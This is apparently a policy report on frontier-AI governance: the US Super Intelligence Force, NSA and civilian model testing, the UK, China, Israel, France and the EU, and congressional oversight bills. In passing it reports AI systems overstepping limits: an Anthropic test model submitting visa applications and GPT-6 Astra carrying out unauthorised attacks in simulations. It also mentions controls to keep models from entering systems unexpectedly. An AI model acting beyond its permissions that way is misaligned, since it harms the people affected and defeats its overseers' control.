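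### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chairman. The other leaders are Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

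The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and keeping control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

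Its leaders nonetheless warned AI companies that week, in language like a regulator's, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

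That choice gives the companies a reason to hesitate before reporting incidents. Michael wrote the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic from defence work, and his department buys from most of Anthropic's competitors. A company that reports an embarrassing incident to him is also telling one of its most important customers. Airlines face a similar problem when they report near misses, so in the United States many of those reports go to NASA, which neither regulates nor punishes airlines. CAISI could have collected incident reports from AI companies in the same way.

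The Force's meeting with companies on 3 December set deadlines for the accord they had signed in September. Besides hiring an outside auditor, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Some of those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

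The auditors have no stated deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It may be slightly more binding than that, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and its chairman sits on the Force. Nobody has yet said that he would use that power to enforce the accord.

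### How voluntary the system is

The government answers talk of licensing first by pointing to the executive order, which forbids a mandatory licence. Most companies can release most models without asking anyone. In the GPT-5.6 case, Axios's source denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed, and said officials only wanted to ensure that very powerful models had adequate safeguards. OpenAI called its decision voluntary. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Clayton describes the relationship as cooperation, which he considers essential to national security and to America's commercial lead.

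Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were turning existing laws into "a backdoor licensing regime". Other critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan worry about favouritism, because a government with no published criteria can let one company sell while making its rival wait with nowhere to appeal.

"Voluntary" seems accurate for early access to an ordinary model, because probably nothing would have happened to a company that refused. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and at least some developers seem to have stayed out of the August framework without consequences.

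OpenAI's position in June was different. Anthropic's best models were offline under an order that had arrived without detailed written reasons, and the official who ran the department that sent the order was now asking whether everyone had approved GPT-5.6. Nobody had to mention export controls for OpenAI to see the risk. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, since Axios's source said it had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic. But Altman told staff in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, which firms don't usually say about arrangements they have freely chosen.

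The code-breaking pause is harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own reasons to be careful, including the harm they would suffer if a thief used their research to rob a bank. But both have publicly quoted an argument against slowing such work, which suggests that they would not have paused it unprompted. No company is known to have refused such a request and released its model or continued its research anyway. That could mean that the requests were reasonable or that companies were afraid to refuse them.

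The early-access programme is voluntary on paper, but that description is misleading for the few models that officials really worry about. Critics are right that the government can in effect withhold permission for those models, though "licensing" is too generous a term, because a company that applies for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and challenge a refusal. Hindustan Times reported that analysts think companies might change their release plans for fear that security officials would slow them down, and vague rules make that fear worse.

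The tests could stay secret even if the law limited how officials hold back a model. Congress could let them do so for a fixed period, such as 30 days, if they gave the developer written reasons and a judge could review the classified evidence in private. American courts already handle secret evidence in surveillance cases. Officials would no longer have to rely on a strained reading of export law, and the developer could find out what it had to fix.

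## How other countries arrange it

American officials can pressure OpenAI or Anthropic because both are American companies that want federal business and need permission to export. Most other governments lack that leverage. Britain and Israel rely heavily on American suppliers, while France has a strong developer of its own, Mistral, and China has several. Whether a country relies on foreign developers or has its own affects how its armed forces buy AI, how its officials find out what a model can do, and what they can order its maker to do.

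### Britain

Britain set up the UK AISI in November 2023 to study and test AI, and left defence purchases to the Ministry of Defence. The institute began in the science and technology department. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute is still in a civilian department but now closer to the prime minister.

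The institute has close links with the security services. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that its scientists work with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess AI abilities with civilian and military uses. They also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director of the institute, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The testers can therefore use secret knowledge without an intelligence agency running the tests, whereas in the United States the head of the NSA decides which models count as covered.

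AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, many times the $10 million that its American counterpart gets. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money covers. Under the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new government biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but accepting that much help from the two companies may make it awkward for the government to disagree with them over a test.

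The institute publishes reports on named models, including an account of its own failures in the July 2026 cyber test. It also gives away its testing software, which the American testers use too. It is less open about which models it has. In January 2026, a minister was asked whether the institute had received the latest models from four developers, and replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

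#### Access that another government can interrupt

The institute gets unreleased models under voluntary agreements and has no legal power to demand them, so its access is poorly protected. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

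Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told Parliament that month that his staff tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements could be true if the Americans had already finished reviewing that model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying that only some American organisations had it.

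*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The institute has sometimes had only days with a model before its release, so a delay that long could easily use up all of its testing time. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon when he announced the new tests. He added that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

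The episode does not seem to have made AISI timid. On 28 September, four days after news of the American request broke, it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

British ministers have slowly become more interested in compulsory measures. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get legal powers, the answer was that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By August 2026, Narayan was willing to consider compulsory testing before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

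On 19 October the UK government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the more modest aim of learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. The two accounts are compatible because the government plans to settle the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting industry.

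Lord Tarassenko, a member of the upper house, has proposed separate amendments on legal powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government has rejected an emergency power to switch off AI systems, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The bill had still not passed at the start of December. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help.

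Even a broad British power would be hard to use against an American company that the US government had told to withhold a model. The company would have to defy one of the two governments, and the US government can stop its exports. Britain could fine the company or restrict its sales, but neither would get the testers the model, and restricting sales would take away a product that British customers use.

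#### Defence buying

The UK Ministry of Defence buys AI under its own rules. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, makes project teams responsible for showing that their AI systems are safe and lawful. No published rule appears to require the ministry to wait for a UK AISI result before it buys a model, and the institute does not approve weapons.

The separation is weaker at ministerial level, where Narayan speaks for the government on the institute and also announced, on 2 December 2026, a contract for Arondite, a British defence company that will help the ministry run AI across its systems, including at the front line. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes this as one of the first two awards from a £180 million programme that makes the state an early customer for British AI firms. Companies test their products in real settings and keep the intellectual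 property. These terms are generous to small suppliers, but a ministry that pays for development without owning the result may depend on the same supplier for years.

### China

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), posts notices for some of its purchases on public websites. Researchers can read them to see what a unit wants and sometimes who won the contract.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still among the biggest winners. But close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were "nontraditional" suppliers, which reported no state ownership. Most of these suppliers were young companies.

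This is good evidence that private firms can sell AI to the PLA, but weaker evidence of how much the PLA depends on them, because counting suppliers gives a software company with two small orders the same weight as a state group with dozens of large ones.

The makers of large language models are even harder to trace. In a 2025 investigation, *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender that names DeepSeek doesn't prove that the company sold anything to the military or even knew about the tender. Its models are open-weight, so a contractor can install them on a military network and charge for the work.

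Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had adapted an early version of Llama, a model made by the American company Meta, into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not see what the researchers did with their copy or take it back.

#### What Chinese officials review

Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services.

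A technical standard of February 2024 requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from undermining the socialist system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of 500 questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of 500 that it ought to answer.

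These pass marks are much clearer than anything the American government has published for frontier models. But the test mostly measures whether a chatbot gives politically and legally acceptable answers. It does not measure hacking ability, so a model could pass and still be excellent at breaking into computer networks. A later government framework covers dangers such as help with weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance and sets no pass mark.

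The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a model that the PLA runs for its own staff. Registration in China wouldn't prevent a foreigner from misusing a downloaded open-weight model.

The Chinese state has extensive formal powers over companies. The regulator can order a company to suspend a service, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. No Chinese AI company has publicly fought the defence ministry over terms of use, as Anthropic did in the United States. That may be because companies agree with the military's plans, because officials settle disagreements in private, or because the military can use open-weight models without the companies' permission.

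Published tenders leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most sensitive systems. They also rarely show whether a contractor delivered a working product, how soldiers use it or what testers found. If notices become scarcer, outsiders can't tell whether the PLA is buying less or publishing less. They also can't tell from public records whether intelligence officials privately examine the best Chinese models before release.

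### Israel

Israel's armed forces build some AI themselves and buy much of the computing power for it from American companies. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was almost 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the army used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

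Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry after employees and journalists raised concerns. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the ministry had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, published 'A million calls an hour'. Their sources said Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Some sources said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft to store or process such data.

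Microsoft opened a second review, with an outside law firm, and on 25 September announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft made that decision without listening to any recordings because, Smith explained, its privacy commitments prevented it from opening a customer's files. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records. These showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

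| What Microsoft could see | What it could not see, or had promised not to look at |
|---|---|
| The services in each account, and the amount of storage and computing used | The recordings |
| The location of the data centres | Who was on the calls |
| Its own staff's messages about the project | What officers did with the results |
| Bills and contracts | Anything on the ministry's own servers |

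Microsoft still had far more control over its service than Anthropic had over Claude on the Pentagon's isolated network, because Microsoft ran the data centres. It could measure usage and turn off the service, but it took seven weeks after the Guardian's report to turn it off. The newspaper reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft's withdrawal probably did little to limit the surveillance.

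Governments have since had good reason to write contracts that prevent suppliers from restricting or withdrawing their services. Israel may already have had such a contract in Nimbus, its $1.2 billion cloud agreement with Google and Amazon. According to a later Guardian report, the agreement forbids the companies to restrict how Israeli agencies use their services, even if the use breaks the companies' ordinary terms. The approval rule in the American NSPM-11 has a similar purpose. A supplier bound by such terms might discover a serious abuse and have no lawful way to stop providing the service.

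No Israeli agency is publicly known to test frontier models before release. The military learns about AI models mostly by using them and building its own. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had been training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. A unit that trains its own model knows what data it was trained on, which it would not know about a model bought from Microsoft. But training on intercepted conversations can also lead the model to treat ordinary talk as suspicious.

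### France and the European Union

France wants its armed forces to have AI that no foreign government can switch off. In December 2025 its defence ministry concluded a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, and announced it the following month. The agreement lets all the armed forces and the ministry's directorates use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers some related public bodies, such as the atomic energy commission. The ministry has not published the full terms or a price.

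The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. It was already working with Mistral on military uses, and it can adapt models to the ministry's own data. The models run on infrastructure that France controls, so an American export order or a cloud company's decision to withdraw service would not immediately cut off the army's access. France still depends on foreign-designed chips to run the servers and on a single French company for the models.

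France also has some testing capacity. In 2025 it created INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and security that coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps run it. INESIA has no general power to block a model. Under the defence code, the government can requisition a company's goods and services in a serious threat to the nation, but not in an ordinary dispute with a supplier. This power would help it keep a system running.

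#### One model, two markets

The European Commission has the most important power to order changes to a civilian model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can contest that.

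Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to the model for its own tests. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American executive order, the Act lets officials insist on access, though it does not require a developer to get a licence before every release.

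The EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private contractor building a military tool. Member states wanted to keep control of their own security, which the EU treaties leave to them.

Suppose Mistral sells one model to banks and also supplies it to the French army.

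| Product | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The model on sale to banks | Yes, including the extra duties if it is powerful enough |
| An army tool built on that model, for military use only | No |
| The same tool, after the army lends it to the police for ordinary crime | Yes, for the police use |
| A model trained for the army and never put on the civilian market | No, as long as its use stays exclusively military |

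Mistral therefore still has duties under the Act for the model it sells to banks and other civilian customers, even when it also sells to the army, but the army's tool remains outside the Act. The same is true of American developers. The Commission can examine a Claude model sold in Europe, but has no say over how the Pentagon uses it.

If the Commission found a dangerous flaw and ordered Mistral to withdraw the model, banks would lose it. The army could probably keep running its own copy, since the order concerns the civilian market, but that copy would have a known flaw, and Mistral might stop maintaining it. If Mistral instead trained the civilian version to refuse more requests, the army might reject the update because it needs help with some of those requests. The two versions would then diverge, and the army would learn less and less about its own from the Commission's tests.

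Information can also fail to reach the developer from the army. If soldiers found that the model sometimes ignores instructions, a hospital using it might have the same problem. But the discovery could be secret, and Mistral can't report an incident that the ministry hasn't told it about. The exclusion protects the army's secrets reasonably well, but the Act doesn't clearly require the army to warn anyone about a fault in a product that civilians also use. France could fix this without revealing an operation by having a cleared engineer at AMIAD describe the fault to the developer in general terms.

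### The arrangements compared

| | How the armed forces buy | How officials learn what a model can do | What officials can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The Ministry of Defence contracts separately from the UK AISI; a new programme favours British firms | Voluntary access to unreleased models, with advice from the intelligence agencies | No power to demand a model; a bill before Parliament may change this |
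| China | Public tenders, secret purchases and free open-weight models | Compulsory content tests for public services; any secret testing is unknown | Suspension of public services; help with intelligence work |
| Israel | American cloud services, alongside models the military builds | Mostly use and in-house development | Contract terms that reportedly stop some suppliers from limiting use |
| France | A ministry-wide agreement with Mistral, on French-controlled infrastructure | Its military AI agency and a national evaluation institute | Requisition in a serious threat |
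| European Commission | It does not buy for national armed forces | Developers' documents and its own tests of civilian models | Changes, restrictions, withdrawal and fines, but nothing for purely military uses |

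## Who checks the agencies

Unlike Britain's civilian testers, the NSA has a stake in the models it examines. It judges which ones are dangerously good at hacking, and it also wants such models for its own hacking.

### Using a model and judging it

Suppose the NSA is examining an unreleased model, and the model finds a flaw in a router sold worldwide. A foreign ministry and hospitals in Ohio both use it. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the hospitals get a patch, but so does the ministry, and American spies lose a way in. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's traffic until somebody else finds the flaw, but the hospitals stay exposed.

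The same conflict runs through the NSA's other decisions about a model.

| Decision | What foreign spying favours | What defending American networks favours |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to label a model as covered | Labelling it, because the label opens the way to early access | Labelling it, so that defenders can prepare |
| Which trusted partners get it early | A short list, because each company that patches its software may close a way into the same software abroad | A long list that includes hospitals and small utilities |
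| How long to ask a developer to wait | A long delay, while the agency has a tool that its targets lack | A delay only until defenders have patched |
| What to do about a fault in a model its own analysts use | Playing it down, so that the work continues | Reporting it, so that other users can protect themselves |

Both interests favour labelling, so nobody at the NSA has much reason to argue that a borderline model is harmless. The interests diverge once the agency has the model.

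The NSA has long had to choose whether to exploit the software flaws its staff find or report them to the maker. It reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after thieves had stolen the tool it used. In May 2017 other attackers used that tool in WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals and many other places. In 2020 the agency told Microsoft about another serious Windows flaw and let the company say so publicly. Other departments can vote on whether the government discloses a software flaw, but Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director only to consult other officials before labelling a model.

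There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted a judgment about a model to suit its own operations, though secrecy would hide it if it had. The encryption warning of December 2026 favoured defence. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies expected, and all three companies involved welcomed the guidance that followed.

### What outsiders can see

Congress's intelligence committees can see the most. The law requires agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities. Their members can read classified test results but can't repeat what they read, and most other members of Congress never see those results. Hickok points out that the executive order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

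*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of June the department had fully withdrawn the order but reserved the right to reconsider. It is unclear whether the lawmakers' questions had any effect.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and from January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. But AI oversight is split between committees that guard their jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a single House panel on AI for that reason. The intelligence committees might therefore examine the NSA's tests while the armed services committees examine the Pentagon's purchases,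 without either seeing how the tests and purchases affected each other.

GAO can read contracts and question officials, and its survey of ten Defense Department AI projects found gaps in monitoring that the department had not publicized. It has more trouble with intelligence agencies, which can refuse to discuss their sources and methods with auditors. The executive order gives GAO no role. GAO could test four chatbots covertly because anyone can buy an account, but it can't get covert access to a classified benchmark that way.

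Inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies, can usually see more classified material than GAO. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general found that parts of the department and some contractors were not consistently protecting the data behind their AI projects, and that some failed even to enforce strong passwords. An outsider could hardly have discovered these lapses. But the Defense Secretary can stop an investigation that touches on intelligence or military operations, although he has to tell Congress. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the department's, along with more than a dozen others. No inspector general is publicly known to have examined how the NSA decides which models are covered.

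Judges can read secret evidence in private and order an agency to stop, as a federal judge did in one of the Anthropic cases. But someone has to sue first, and a company that has quietly agreed to a request seldom will. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the June export controls, but the department withdrew them that month, which usually leaves a court with little to decide. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence on the grounds that it would reveal state secrets.

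Reporters depend on what insiders choose to tell them. Reporters revealed the NSA's request for a pause in code-breaking research, but according to VandeHei, the talks had been going on in secret since the summer. No reporter could inspect the research to judge whether the pause was justified.

### A civilian tester without a permanent head

CAISI could check the NSA's technical judgment better than any of these bodies, because its staff have tested the same kinds of model. But its budget is small, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes its unsettled leadership. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

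Two former officials also told the news agency that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could use this to soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a broader danger in putting security officials such as Jay Clayton and Emil Michael in charge. He thinks they treat model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and neglect consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

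Others expect the closer tie to bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. That is plausible, because officials seem to have paid it little attention in the dispute over Anthropic's models. With direct access to the White House, CAISI might at least get officials to read its test results before they make a decision.

Because the line is informal, an official who rings a tester and suggests a gentler conclusion may leave no record and break no rule. Congress could get most of the benefit with less of the risk by requiring the centre to send each result to the White House and the relevant committees at the same time. The order to stop publishing had already taken away much of CAISI's independence, because a tester that can't publish can't show that anyone overruled it.

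Outside auditors don't clearly solve this. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can replace a private evaluator or restrict its access, while a government tester doesn't need the company's business. But CAISI also needs the companies' consent to test unreleased models.

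### Oversight in the defence acts

Congress's annual defence authorisation act for 2026 contains several provisions on AI. Section 1535 ordered the Defense Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the committee's subject as the military implications of artificial general intelligence and other advanced AI. The act doesn't define artificial general intelligence, but according to Lawfare the term usually means AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought.

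AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist;
- forecast how AI will develop and what adversaries will do with it;
- work out how commanders will keep control of AI and override it, and plan defences against enemy AI.

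The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, lead the committee. The other named members include the vice chiefs of the armed services, Michael as under secretary for research, and Cameron Stanley as the department's AI chief. The Secretary can add people from innovation centres, but the law doesn't require any independent members. The committee must meet at least every three months and will dissolve at the end of 2027.

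Its most useful duty is a report to Congress, due from the deputy secretary on 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part, so outsiders will be able to see whether the department has a definite plan for keeping control of very capable systems, unless all the relevant details are in the classified annex.

Section 1533 is closer to ordinary oversight. It creates a team to set department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) adds that the team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and brief Congress. Stanley leads this team too. Because his office's main job is to get AI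 into service, he will know the systems well, but he would be reporting on his own purchases.

The act also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

The 2027 act is unfinished, but the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. Such a programme could help because a fault that one unit finds in a chatbot probably affects other units too, and no single office sees the whole problem.

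Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the bill eight days earlier, citing military action against Iran and the overall cost. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This may be a more effective way to get reports finished quickly than setting another deadline.

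By early December negotiators were settling a final text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach limits on chip sales to China and expected to release the package within days. Until they do, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that it still includes the incident programme or the language protecting companies that decline contract terms.

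### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a civilian alternative in July. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. An earlier draft would instead have written CAISI into law, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The bill applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the under secretary about a serious safety incident within 72 hours. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would examine how the company handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion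 in damage. It would also cover models that the company uses only internally, which the present review largely misses.

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Suppose the Secretary concludes on 1 March that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, and notifies four congressional committees by 4 March.
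2. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the company the information behind the order and prove the case.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons and a published version. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. A federal court in Washington can review the final order.

This process is much fairer than a letter that takes effect on a Friday night. But until the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order under the bill could end without a judge looking at the evidence. Showing the company that evidence would also be awkward if it came from a classified NSA test.

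The bill makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could challenge any other attempt in court. But the limit depends on the official's reason, so an official who asked a company to hold back a model for fear that China might steal it could argue that the limit didn't apply.

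The bill also barely regulates the agencies' own conduct. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a military operation that went badly wrong while using a commercial model might not count. Notices of emergency orders go to the commerce and judiciary committees, not to the armed services or intelligence committees that oversee the NSA. GAO would have to report each year on whether the private verifiers are independent, but it would get no new power to examine secret government tests.

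*Congress moves at tech pace*, a broadly favourable review from the Canary Institute, an AI policy group, identifies practical weaknesses in the bill. It provides no money and no power to demand documents, and it doesn't protect employees who report their company. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation and could presumably dismiss an inconvenient one. The review compares this with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks under an executive order. The Trump administration dissolved that board in January 2025, while it was investigating a Chinese breach of American telephone networks. A body created by statute is harder to abolish, but it may not achieve much without funding.

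The bill has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

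### Civilian control or the NSA

Trahan wants a civilian agency because its work would be more open. Another reason is that it would keep testing separate from spying, since a Commerce official who tests a model doesn't also use it to break into foreign networks. Hickok adds a commercial reason, that few foreign governments will trust an American spy agency to certify the AI they buy.

VandeHei favors the NSA, which he calls the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at and around its headquarters, some with highly classified tools. They know which foreign hackers are active and what those hackers can already do, so they can tell whether a model would add to those abilities. Companies may also speak more freely to an agency that is used to keeping secrets. If OpenAI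 finds a weakness in the cryptography protecting banks, it would be worrying to send the details to a small civilian office with high staff turnover.

VandeHei is probably right about code-breaking, but he overstates his case for frontier models in general. CAISI also tests them, and the Energy Department's weapons scientists know more about nuclear risks than the NSA does. The staffing argument is also partly circular, since CAISI lacks people because the government gives it only $10 million a year. Britain's institute shows that a civilian body can hire good testers and get access to secret information when it needs it.

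A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful AI models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The choice of department is a compromise of sorts, because it is civilian but already has classified laboratories. It also builds nuclear weapons, so it is not neutral about military technology, though it has less use than the NSA for a model that breaks into computers.

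The NSA's skills justify having it run the cyber tests, but they are a weaker reason to let its director also set the threshold and make the final decision. A civilian official with a security clearance could make that decision from the NSA's results, and would have to explain any departure from them in writing. This would add a few days to a 30-day review, and the official might defer to the experts every time, but someone outside the agency would have read the evidence.

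### People who work on both sides

These bodies all draw on a small group of people who understand frontier AI, many of whom have worked for both the government and its suppliers. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, stepped down as NSA director in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. In 2025, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defense secretary.

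People from the industry also take government roles. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. OpenAI won its $200 million Pentagon agreement within days. The timing shows why the arrangement makes people suspicious, but it doesn't show favouritism, because officials negotiate such agreements over months.

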